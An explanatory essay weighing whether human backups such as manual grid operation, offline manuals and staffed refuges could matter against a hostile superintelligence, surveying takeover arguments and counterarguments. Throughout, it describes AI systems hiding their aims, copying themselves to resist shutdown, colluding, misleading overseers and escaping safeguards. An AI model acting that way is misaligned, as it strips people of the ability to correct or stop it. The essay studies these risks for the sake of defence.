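# Would human backups be of any use against a hostile superintelligence?

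## The argument and what it says about human backups

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition covers "virtually all domains of interest". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that these domains include planning, persuasion and manipulation as well as calculation.

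Some writers imagine relying on a superintelligence, called a guardian AI, to protect humanity against pandemics, wars and above all other AIs. Their proposals differ a good deal in how much it would do. One commenter in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested the goal "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it for a single act, stopping everyone else from building a lethal one. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) dismisses the idea of a guardian AI as a literal deus ex machina and the pinnacle of hubris.

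If people came to rely on a guardian, they would have to decide which capacities to keep in case it failed. A human backup is any capacity that stays in human hands for that purpose. Three examples are enough for most of what follows.

One backup is a corps of engineers who can run a power grid by hand. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment, and software does much of the matching. The engineers would open and close breakers at substations, restart dead power stations and agree by radio on who generates how much. This backup addresses what Sotos calls "systems denial", the risk that a modern society might be unable to function once its internet-connected systems stop. Sotos points to the ransomware attacks on the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, but calls the risk debatable because civilisation managed well enough in 1995 without depending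 on a global internet.

Another backup is an offline store of technical manuals, drawings and recipes, on paper or disc, detailed enough for someone new to the work to make fertiliser or rebuild a generator.

The last is a staffed refuge. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes the proposal as well-stocked shelters "constantly staffed with people trained to rebuild civilization". The *2015 Refuges Summary* (2015) lists four qualities of a good refuge. Isolation keeps the catastrophe out, secrecy keeps other survivors out, self-sufficiency lets the refuge run without deliveries, and a continuous population means nobody has to get there in time.

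### A guardian that turns, and a rival that arrives

A guardian can turn on the people it protects or fail to stop some other AI. Either way, people face a hostile superintelligence. "Hostile" here describes what the AI does to people and implies nothing about its feelings, so a system that pursues a badly chosen goal at everyone's expense is hostile.

A guardian that turns hostile doesn't need to break in, because it can already see into hospitals and laboratories to watch for pandemics and has access to control rooms to protect the grid. People also act on its advice because it has served them well for years. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why developers might voluntarily hand over this kind of control, including competitive pressure, ethical conviction, desperation and confidence that the AI is safe. Formal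 limits on the AI's authority may not constrain it much either. In one of Sotala's cases, an AI only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody will risk their job by going against it, so the AI is in charge in practice. A sensible government would probably have asked the guardian to help plan the human backups, in which case the guardian knows where the refuge is.

A rival AI, meaning a hostile AI that arises separately from the guardian, starts with less. It may have escaped from its developers and have to gather money and machines while they hunt for it. The guardian may also oppose it. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) call it "AI enforcement" when one or more AIs prevent another from gaining a dominating lead. The enforcing AIs must be motivated and able to do this, and since the first AI to get ahead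 may stay ahead, it may have to be the enforcer.

If the guardian turns on people, the human backup is all they have. If the threat is a rival, the guardian may still be fighting it, with the engineers and the refuge in reserve, and people depend on that backup alone only if the guardian loses. By then the rival might be badly damaged, or it might be stronger than anything people had planned for.

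### The argument step by step

The capability-gap argument is the argument that none of this preparation could affect the outcome. In numbered form:

1. The AI is far more able than all people together.
2. It wants an outcome that people would resist.
3. It can foresee, disable or go around whatever people have kept.
4. So the backup changes nothing.

Step 1 compares the AI with humanity as a whole, including its armies, laboratories and ordinary computers. This assumes more than superintelligence, because an AI could outdo every individual at every task and still be one system against eight billion people. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that rebuilds Bostrom's reasoning as a chain of propositions, starts the chain with the claim that a system with enough intelligence relative to the others will determine the fate of the world. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines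 intelligence in a measurable way. Without such a definition, nobody can say how large a gap "far more able" requires.

Step 2 doesn't require the AI to be malicious. The usual reasoning, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI, and almost any goal gives the AI reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from being changed. So when people notice that something has gone wrong and try to correct it, the AI resists.

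Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which covers three different situations. The AI could foresee the grid engineers' plan, since drills leave rosters and manuals behind. It could disable the plan by wrecking the large transformers, which would leave the engineers with nothing to operate. It might go around the offline library without ever touching it, because its own plan never depended on people being ignorant.

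Swoboda and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the most obvious backup, the off switch. They argue that a superintelligence would expect people to reach for it and would already have copied itself to many networks and locations. It might also have worked itself so deeply into power grids, financial networks and communications that shutting it down would disrupt society. (A guardian would not need to do this by stealth, because people would have installed it there.) In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky adds that an AI of this kind would give no sign of its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning. People holding a backup would then have little or no warning that they needed to use it.

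People have been making this argument for a while, in conversation as well as in print. Gizmodo, drawing on a New York Times history of OpenAI, reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX shortly after the two met in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would offer an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk reportedly had no answer. Hassabis's reply applies step 3 to a Mars colony, which is about as isolated as a refuge can get.

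Versions of the argument vary in tone. According to the publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), a superintelligence "would crush us" in a conflict, and the contest would not be close. Sotos, who opposes the argument, describes a belief that an AI as far above people as people are above beetles would evade every defence, so all work on defence is doomed.

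### Decisive strategic advantage

The argument assumes that the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum quote his definition, from page 78 of his book, as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for the AI "to achieve complete world domination".

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines a decisive strategic advantage more specifically, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. This makes step 3 of the numbered argument true by definition. Using the engineers, the library or the refuge is a possible move, so an AI with such an advantage could counter it. The dispute is then about whether a real AI would ever have that advantage, and how soon.

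A decisive strategic advantage also depends on circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since it may require safety from every present and future attack. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly notes that both sides in any conflict can lose, so making the other side lose is not the same as winning.

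An AI can fall well short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and still do terrible harm. Sotala therefore defines a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths. An AI at this level might kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed attempt to take over. Anyone planning a refuge or a seed store has reason to care about that case, which the definition of a decisive advantage doesn't cover.

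### Five things a backup might be for

Step 4 does not specify what a backup is for. A backup might be meant to prevent defeat, delay it, deter an attack, let some people survive, or let survivors recover. The claim that it "changes nothing" means something different for each purpose and needs different evidence.

A backup is useless for preventing defeat if the AI is just as likely to win with it in place as without it. The numbered argument most directly supports the claim that backups are useless in this sense, because if the AI can counter every human move, no backup will stop it.

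A side that is certain to lose can still delay its defeat. To call the grid engineers useless here, one has to show either that they would cause no delay or that the delay would be worth nothing. Its worth depends partly on who else is fighting. A month of working hospitals and radio links could matter a great deal if a guardian was still resisting a rival, and much less if no help was coming, though people would presumably want the month anyway.

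Deterrence works before any fighting starts. Barrett and Baum define it as persuading another agent to refrain from an action by convincing it that the action is not in its own interest. A little arithmetic shows what that involves. Let V be the value the AI puts on victory, W the value it puts on leaving things as they are, p its chance of winning and C the cost of the fight, and count defeat as zero. The AI attacks if

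pV − C > W.

A backup deters if it lowers p or raises C enough to reverse the inequality. Suppose, with invented figures, that V = 100 and W = 60. An AI with p = 0.99 and C = 1 expects 98 from attacking, and a backup that cut p to 0.9 and raised C to 10 would still leave it with 80. An AI with p = 0.7 and C = 5 expects 65, and lowering p to 0.64 would be enough to make it hold off. A backup can therefore deter without any prospect of winning. Barrett and Baum report Bostrom's view that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be undeterrable, which corresponds to a p close to 1 and a C close to 0.

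Deterrence has two complications. First, W can change. Sotala points out that an AI that expects a competitor to move first may attack even with a small chance of success, because waiting would reduce that chance further. Such an AI may be weak and still hard to deter. Second, a backup deters an AI only if the AI knows about it, whereas a refuge is supposed to be secret, so the same bunker cannot easily serve both purposes.

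As a claim about survival, "useless" means that nobody in the refuge would live. Beckstead comes close to this claim. He puts runaway AI in a group of "overkill" scenarios, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. But an AI would need a reason to find and kill everyone as well as the ability. Barrett and Baum's model treats these as separate conditions, so a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage causes a catastrophe only if its goals are also unsafe. An AI could take over the world without exterminating humanity, and it might not bother to kill a few thousand people in a mountain, though it might if it expected them to build another AI one day.

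Recovery depends on the most conditions. In Beckstead's account, a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so unaided. A refuge can therefore be useless because the damage was too great, or because enough people, skills and supplies remain elsewhere to rebuild without it. If the catastrophe is a hostile AI rather than an asteroid, the survivors also need the AI to be gone, crippled or indifferent to them. The offline library is mainly useful for recovery, and may be worth having for the people who come afterwards even if it does nothing to prevent defeat.

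### Three positions and four questions

According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. There are three broad positions on what this uncertainty means for backups.

On the capability-gap view, a superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that no backup could affect the outcome. On the physical-limits view, even a brilliant plan needs machines and materials that take time to make and move, and prepared people can use that time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that comparatively slow progress in robotics may keep AI from producing weapons fast enough to gain a decisive advantage, at least in the short term. On the limited-adversary view, many of the hostile AIs that people might actually face would be only somewhat superhuman, damaged, short of resources or at odds with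 other AIs, so a backup could matter against them even if it were useless against the strongest imaginable opponent.

Four questions divide them:

- How far does superior skill make up for fewer resources? If a clever enough AI can win from almost nothing, the time that physical limits give people shrinks towards zero.
- Could an AI keep running without people? One that could not, because it was not yet what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient, would have a reason to keep at least some people alive.
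- Could people stop an attack that was already under way, and run essential services by hand while they did it?
- Could survivors recover, with the AI defeated or still at large?

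## The view that no human backup could matter

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a war between humanity and a superintelligence to go like "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the line from their book, whose chapter on the subject is titled *We'd Lose*. Even a well-trained, well-led regiment would lose, and more supplies or better reserves would not help, because nothing it could add from 1825 would match modern machine guns. On this view, the grid engineers, the offline library and the refuge would not change the outcome of a war with a superintelligence either.

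The comparison with a modern army assumes that the superintelligence already has its weapons, but it would start as software and have to acquire them. Much of the case therefore consists of reasons to think that it would do so quickly.

### Where the advantage would come from

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the factor is at least 10,000 on existing hardware. At that rate, the AI could do about fourteen months of human thinking in an hour. If the grid engineers needed eight hours to restart a dead region, the AI would have the equivalent of about nine years to plan its response.

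A superintelligence might also need less evidence than people do to learn the same things. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself, without studying human games. Evidence limits how much anyone can learn, but the limit is high. One unpredictable bit of information, such as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the probability spread over competing hypotheses. Twenty such bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2^20), and people usually need far more evidence than that.

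Fast thinking helps less when most of a job is waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, using the example of a three-hour shopping trip with two of the hours spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip goes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction f of a job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

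1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

For the shopping trip f is 2/3, and no vehicle, however fast, could get the total speed-up beyond 3.

They reply that a clever enough AI would shorten the hour in the shop as well. It could find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever way the uncertain fact turns out. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was given fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. This shows that people can speed up a bottleneck by working on it, but the project still took thirteen years. Reading DNA also suits automation unusually well, so the example is weak evidence of how much an AI could shorten the building of a chip factory.

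A grid engineer takes years to train, and that skill is lost when the engineer dies. An AI that had learned the job could copy itself in minutes, and every copy would have the whole skill from the start. A human backup meant to wear the AI down would do badly, because the AI could replace its losses faster than people could replace theirs, at least while it had computers to run on.

Separate superintelligences might also join forces. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out. They could reason about each other's code to check that a promise was binding, which people cannot do reliably. In his example, one AI designs a machine and another inspects the design. The designer secretly wants staples and the inspector secretly wants paperclips, so the designer commits to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets the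 design through. A guardian AI at war with a rival might settle on similar terms while the grid engineers were still in reserve. Yudkowsky supports this with reasoning and has no experimental evidence. Kraus suggests that preventing widespread collusion might not require perfectly aligned AI systems.

People can only prepare for attacks they can imagine. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. He allows that a superintelligence might fail to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. But the world is much less well understood than tic-tac-toe, and he thinks the human mind is especially full of regularities that nobody has worked out. Engineers might drill for jammed breakers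 and cut cables, and the attack could still come through something nobody had thought of.

Engineers generally make a backup reliable by watching it fail and then fixing it, but they might never get to do this with a backup against a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky holds that the first real failure against such an AI would kill everyone, leaving no one to fix the backup. Practising on weaker AIs would be of limited help, and a strategically aware AI could mislead people about its abilities, including how intelligent it is.

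The remaining advantage is technology that people do not have. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is hard to discuss, since a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next hundred years. They reason from biology. Living cells prove that tiny self-copying machines are possible, and evolution is a poor designer because it builds only through small changes that each have to pay off at once. In the giraffe, a nerve connecting the brain to the throat runs down the neck, round the aorta and back up, a distance of fifteen feet. A designer who could start afresh should do better. In 1998 Rob Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, worked out a design for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen by volume as a natural one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that designing such a cell is not the same as being able to build it. It is only their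 "best guess" that a superintelligence could develop machinery of this general kind, based on their view that the problem is mostly one of thinking.

They think humanity would lose even without such inventions, and they wrote the long story in their book so that the AI takes over without them. In the story, an AI named Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, all before it becomes a true superintelligence. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have made each obstacle Sable clears harder to overcome. AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check an AI's messages for signs of malice. However, most of these precautions are meant to keep an AI from escaping, and they would help people less after it had escaped.

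Yudkowsky is as pessimistic about refuges as he is about defence. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He evidently expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, including anyone sheltering inside a mountain.

### Prepotent AI and the conditions people need

An AI might be beyond human control without being a superintelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. The change must also be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

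They describe several abilities that might be enough. An AI might outdo the world's best scientists, engineers and industrialists combined, or be so persuasive that nations gave up control of their resources. It might also multiply too fast for people to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. The threat is therefore broader, since an AI would need only one overwhelming ability. But narrow backups might also be useful, because the same virus fails against an animal that is already immune.

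Critch and Krueger then argue that people would probably not survive a prepotent AI because of what they call "human fragility". A human body needs oxygen, liquid water, complex food, air and water free of many poisons, and tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. An AI changing the planet for its own purposes would not need to keep conditions within the range humans can survive, and moving even one condition far enough outside that range would be fatal.

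Critch and Krueger regard any particular route to extinction as unlikely but think it much more likely that some route leads there. To see how both can be true, suppose that people depend on seven conditions and that the AI's activities have a one in five chance of ruining each, independently of the rest. The chance that all seven survive is 0.8^7, or about 21%. These figures are invented, and real changes to air, water and temperature would be linked.

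The argument is especially strong against the refuge. People need machines to survive on the sea floor or in outer space, and a sealed refuge is a machine of that sort. It would have to keep working for as long as the world outside stayed unliveable, which might be for ever if nobody could reverse the change. The offline library would not help much either, since knowing how to make fertiliser is no use where nothing can grow.

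The paper is less bleak in its details. Critch and Krueger count an AI as unstoppable even if people can still alter the nature of its impact on the world, and they say humanity might keep some ability to channel that impact after a prepotent AI is deployed. A backup meant for delay or survival could still do some good in that case. Their pessimism also concerns an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI, which they compare with an arbitrarily generated planet. Nobody will choose an AI at random, but Critch and Krueger leave open whether developers' care would be enough to keep the Earth habitable.

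### A takeover without new technology

Some people reject the capability-gap argument because they don't believe in the inventions. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried taking the inventions away. His imaginary superintelligence is loose on the internet, wants everyone dead, thinks much faster than people and can copy itself. It cannot improve its own design or develop any fundamentally new technology, and it has to follow a simple plan that a person could understand. Mowshowitz thought that it would obviously still win. He put the plan to Twitter users one step at a time:

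1. The AI gets resources, including a lot of money.
2. It gets people to do what it wants, for pay or for other reasons.
3. It accomplishes things in the physical world.
4. It stops other superintelligences from existing.
5. It accumulates more power.
6. It repeats the earlier steps as needed.
7. People notice, but they don't shut down the internet and ban computers.
8. The AI's human allies take control.
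9. It does whatever it wants, and automates the infrastructure.
10. It kills everyone.

At each step voters had to assume that the earlier ones had worked. They could answer that the step was more than 90% likely to work, that it would probably work, or that it probably wouldn't.

Few of them doubted that the AI could make money or hire people. Step 4 was the most disputed, with 48.6% against it and 43.7% in favour. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1% thought it was not. (The rest presumably chose the option for people who only wanted to see the results.)

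This was a Twitter poll with a self-selected sample, which Mowshowitz calls biased, and he makes no claim about what the average person thinks. At most, the poll shows which steps this audience found harder to accept, not whether the plan would work. Even that is less certain because many voters seem to have ignored the instructions. Mowshowitz thinks mostly the same 30% rejected every step from 6 to 10. About a third thought humans would survive step 10, which begins with a hostile AI already in control of the future and all the infrastructure it needs.

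A sceptic can multiply the chances of the steps in the AI's plan, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9^10, or about 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. But an AI that has already grown rich, suppressed its competitors and gathered power has shown that it is good at carrying out such steps, so the later figures ought to be high. With the first four steps at 90% and the last six at 99%, the plan works 62% of the time, and nearly all the doubt comes from the early steps.

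Mowshowitz agrees that step 4 is the crux. If other superintelligences exist, they can fight back, and he accepts that this would be a different scenario and something like a fair fight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it plausible but not obvious that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one. If so, the most a human backup could do towards victory is keep a friendly AI in the fight.

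The backups that people control directly matter mostly at step 7. Mowshowitz expects people to notice the AI and argue about it, while the AI pays some of them and many companies profit from it. Even if the world agreed to act, he doubts anyone could find all the computers the AI was running on. He cares little whether step 10 is complete, because a few survivors in bunkers would still have lost the future.

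Mowshowitz acknowledges one gap in his account. Modern societies are full of weak points, and ambitious humans ought to be able to carry out a plan made of ordinary steps, yet they seldom try. He attributes this mainly to human limits. People can be in only one place at a time, live a limited number of years, have trouble coordinating with allies and fear retaliation. One commenter replied that a model which can't explain why people don't do these things is missing something central, and that anyone drawing conclusions from it should keep that in mind. The objection is fair, because whatever restrains ambitious people might also restrain an AI, unless it consists only of limits that an AI would lack.

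### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could win without being cleverer than people. He imagined that around 2036 somebody builds an AI able to do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it would already have the hardware to run a great many copies. If training takes C units of computing and one copy uses r units a year, the same computing could run C/r copies for a year.

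Karnofsky took estimates of both quantities from a report by Ajeya Cotra and calculated that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That was more than a thousand times Google's staff, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

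Karnofsky concedes more to the defenders than Yudkowsky does. If people realised in time, they could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers, which would drastically reduce the number of AIs. So the AIs would have to behave well until they had somewhere to run that people couldn't switch off, perhaps on property that human allies had rented for them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he notes that in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of winning together. A human backup could be of some use while the AIs still depend on servers that people can reach.

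Karnofsky was forecasting the 2030s, but the hardware has come sooner. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI hardware, and warn that delays in building data centres could reduce the total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion for agents running on cheap models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which dates the finding to 18 November 2026, compares this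 with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

These totals are in the same range as Karnofsky's, about eight years before his date, but they measure something different. He counted copies of a single AI, each with the abilities of a skilled remote worker, running on one developer's computers. Li and Bye count the agents that all the new hardware could run, whoever owns it and whatever the agents can do. Hundreds of millions of agents doing errands for different owners would need a shared hostile goal and a way to coordinate before they could act as an army, and memory shipments don't show whether they would have either. The new estimates do largely remove one possible doubt about Karnofsky's argument, that there might not be enough computers.

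### What follows from the definition

Part of the case is true by definition. A superintelligence will plan better than any person and see options that people miss.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and define superintelligence, in a phrase that Kraus quotes, as "smarter than humanity collectively". That definition makes the first step of the capability-gap argument automatically true, so the question becomes whether the hostile AI that people actually face would fit it. The same difficulty arises in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky writes that an AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" would easily make itself independent of human infrastructure. Since "sufficiently high" can mean as high as necessary, the claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't help us judge whether a particular AI has reached that level.

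The claims that a superintelligence would be fast and could be copied are predictions about hardware, and neither definition includes them. An AI could be brilliant but slow, and so large that only one data centre could run it. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the prediction about copying looks sound.

The position on unforeseen strategies is more complicated. A superintelligence would by definition think of plans that people can't, but it is a further claim that one of those plans wins. No amount of cleverness beats a careful player at tic-tac-toe, because there is no winning plan to find. The argument's third step, that the AI can foresee, disable or go around whatever people have kept, therefore needs the world to contain winning plans that are within the AI's reach. That claim can take two forms:

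- For every backup, there is some plan that defeats it.
- There is some plan that defeats every backup.

The second claim is much stronger. A guardian that turned hostile might need only the first to be true, because it would probably know what the backups were and could prepare a separate countermeasure for each. A rival that had never heard of the refuge would need something closer to the second, a single plan within its resources that worked whatever backups people had kept.

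Yudkowsky writes that losing to a hostile superintelligence could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second, which would leave no time for any backup to operate. But his example of how this might happen depends on technology that does not yet exist. In Mowshowitz's scenario, the AI has no such technology, so it has to gather power in stages while people fail to react. In Karnofsky's, the AIs have to hide until they have somewhere safe to run. Scenarios that assume fewer inventions leave more time for people to act.

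A prepotent AI is unstoppable by definition, so no backup could stop it. Whether anyone will build one is an empirical question. The fragility argument is also empirical, because it depends on what the AI does to the air and water and how quickly.

The definition of superintelligence covers mental tasks, not factories, freight or chemical reactions. Greater intelligence doesn't make a given cell culture grow faster, so Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that an AI's waits would be short depends on the speed of physical processes as well as on the AI's intelligence.

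## The view that physical limits give prepared people time

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, starts his case against the capability-gap argument with the point that a mind with no way to act on the world can't hurt anyone. He separates the "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons and laboratories. Words count as a peripheral system too, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution. A superintelligence that could neither communicate nor move anything would be like a patient with locked-in syndrome.

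Sotos thinks the danger of an intelligence lies mostly in the tools it controls. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, and he killed a million people in two years of peace because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. Snakes have tiny brains, but their venom kills about 100,000 people a year. A new superintelligence would have to begin with existing tools, so people could make themselves safer by controlling those tools, even without understanding the superintelligence. The United States has spent decades on controls to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Food, water and energy systems have no comparable protection, although many of them depend on the internet.

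This reasoning works better against a rival AI than against a guardian AI. A rival might face conditions like those in Switzerland if people had secured their tools in time, but people who install a guardian give it those tools themselves.

### The vulnerability window

Sotos calls the belief that all defence is doomed "mistaken hopelessness". One of his reasons is that a superintelligence may never appear, whereas malicious people with specialised software already exist, and better defences would help against them. That is a good reason to build better defences, but it doesn't show that they would work against a superintelligence.

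Sotos's other reason, which is more relevant here, is that an AI could become superintelligent before it became invulnerable. He imagines a machine that reaches superintelligence in minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan. If the plan requires the DNA sequence of every living person, or a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world, the machine still has to wait for those things. The vulnerability window is the time between when an AI forms a hostile plan and when it obtains the physical things the plan needs. During this window, people may still be able to wreck the plan.

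How much use they can make of it depends on when they notice. Let A be the time the AI needs to gather what it lacks, D the time before people detect the plan, and R the time they take to respond. People can act before the window closes only if

D + R < A.

Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 180 days and D is 120. A government that needs 90 days to organise a response would be a month too late. One with trained staff and rehearsed plans might need only 30 days and be ready with a month to spare. But if the AI stays hidden until day 170, the prepared government would also be too late.

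Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to hide its aims until it is nearly certain of winning, which would push D close to A. Sotos estimates neither quantity. Gathering materials is harder to hide than thinking, because somebody has to make, sell and deliver them, so a rival that suddenly ordered a lot of laboratory equipment might attract attention. But a guardian's orders would look like part of its job, so it could stock up for years while protecting people from pandemics, and the window might close before anyone had a reason to investigate.

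### What one more dangerous mind adds

Sotos also tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add to a world that is already dangerous. Suppose that N people or machines are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same independent probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does it for t years is (1 − P)^(Nt). Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives civilisation's median lifetime:

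t = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P)).

Sotos has molecular biologists in mind. With N = 3,000 and P = one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 such biologists, the median is only 23 years, and adding the same superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

The result is reassuring only because it treats the superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a far more murderous machine, with a P of 0.05 a year, and notes that its arrival would be equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation. Putting that machine into the formula alongside the original 3,000 biologists gives

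t = ln(0.5) / (3,000 ln(1 − 0.000001) + ln(1 − 0.05)) ≈ 13 years.

The superintelligence now shortens civilisation's median lifetime by about 218 years instead of 28 days. Someone who accepts the capability-gap argument would choose a much higher P for a hostile superintelligence. If P is 0.9 a year, the median lifetime drops below four months.

Sotos replies that 50,000 people with this ability are a nearer and more likely prospect than software that would try to kill everyone. He counts about 180,000 scientists who each wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years, and adding the hostile software would lower it only to about 3.0. The software adds little only because people would probably have ended civilisation anyway. The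 assumed risk also looks too high. More than five years have passed since Sotos published these figures in August 2021, and if they were right, civilisation had a little under a 40% chance of lasting this long, so its survival is weak evidence against them.

The two sides disagree about P itself, so the formula can't settle whether backups are useless. But it does support Sotos's practical advice, because when P is small, halving it for everyone roughly doubles the median lifetime, and better control of dangerous tools could lower P for both people and AIs.

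### Safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits

Sotos gives a reason to limit an AI's tools but doesn't say much about how to do it. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of a paper they wrote for the research organisation RAND, takes up this problem. They hypothesise that people can base reliable safeguards on limits that bind even a superintelligence. These are limits on what anyone can compute, what they can learn from the information they have, and how they can manipulate matter.

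Vermeer and Heitzenrater approach the problem as security engineers, who begin by stating exactly what an attacker can do. In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. If AIvan can find the keys stored on their computers, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume greater abilities for AIvan, up to the discovery of new physics, Alice and Bob add shielding against stray radio signals, then encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a string of truly random characters that they use once and destroy. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't expect any arrangement to be perfect, but each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing or energy and makes it more likely that somebody notices. In the terms used above, the layers raise A and lower D.

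They present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection before investigators identified it. A superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. Careful engineering also takes years of checking, and people might not have that long if AI improved very quickly.

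A society has much more to protect than Alice and Bob, who have only one message. If an AI killed 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, and threatened to kill more unless the rest obeyed, it would not have to defeat every army or find the refuge. To rule this out, people would have to secure every weapon, water supply, food system and industrial plant that could cause deaths on that scale, while the AI would need to breach only one. Encryption also would not help against a weapon that nobody had thought of.

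The scenario does assume that the AI wants something from the survivors, possibly their labour, and that they believe it could strike again. The first strike would also end any doubt that people were under attack, so an AI that had not finished its preparations would be taking a risk. Hardening has a large advantage over making a particular AI safe because it offers some protection whoever built the AI, including someone who copied an open model and removed its safeguards. But 80 million deaths is a demanding standard, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example does not come close to showing that a whole society could meet it.

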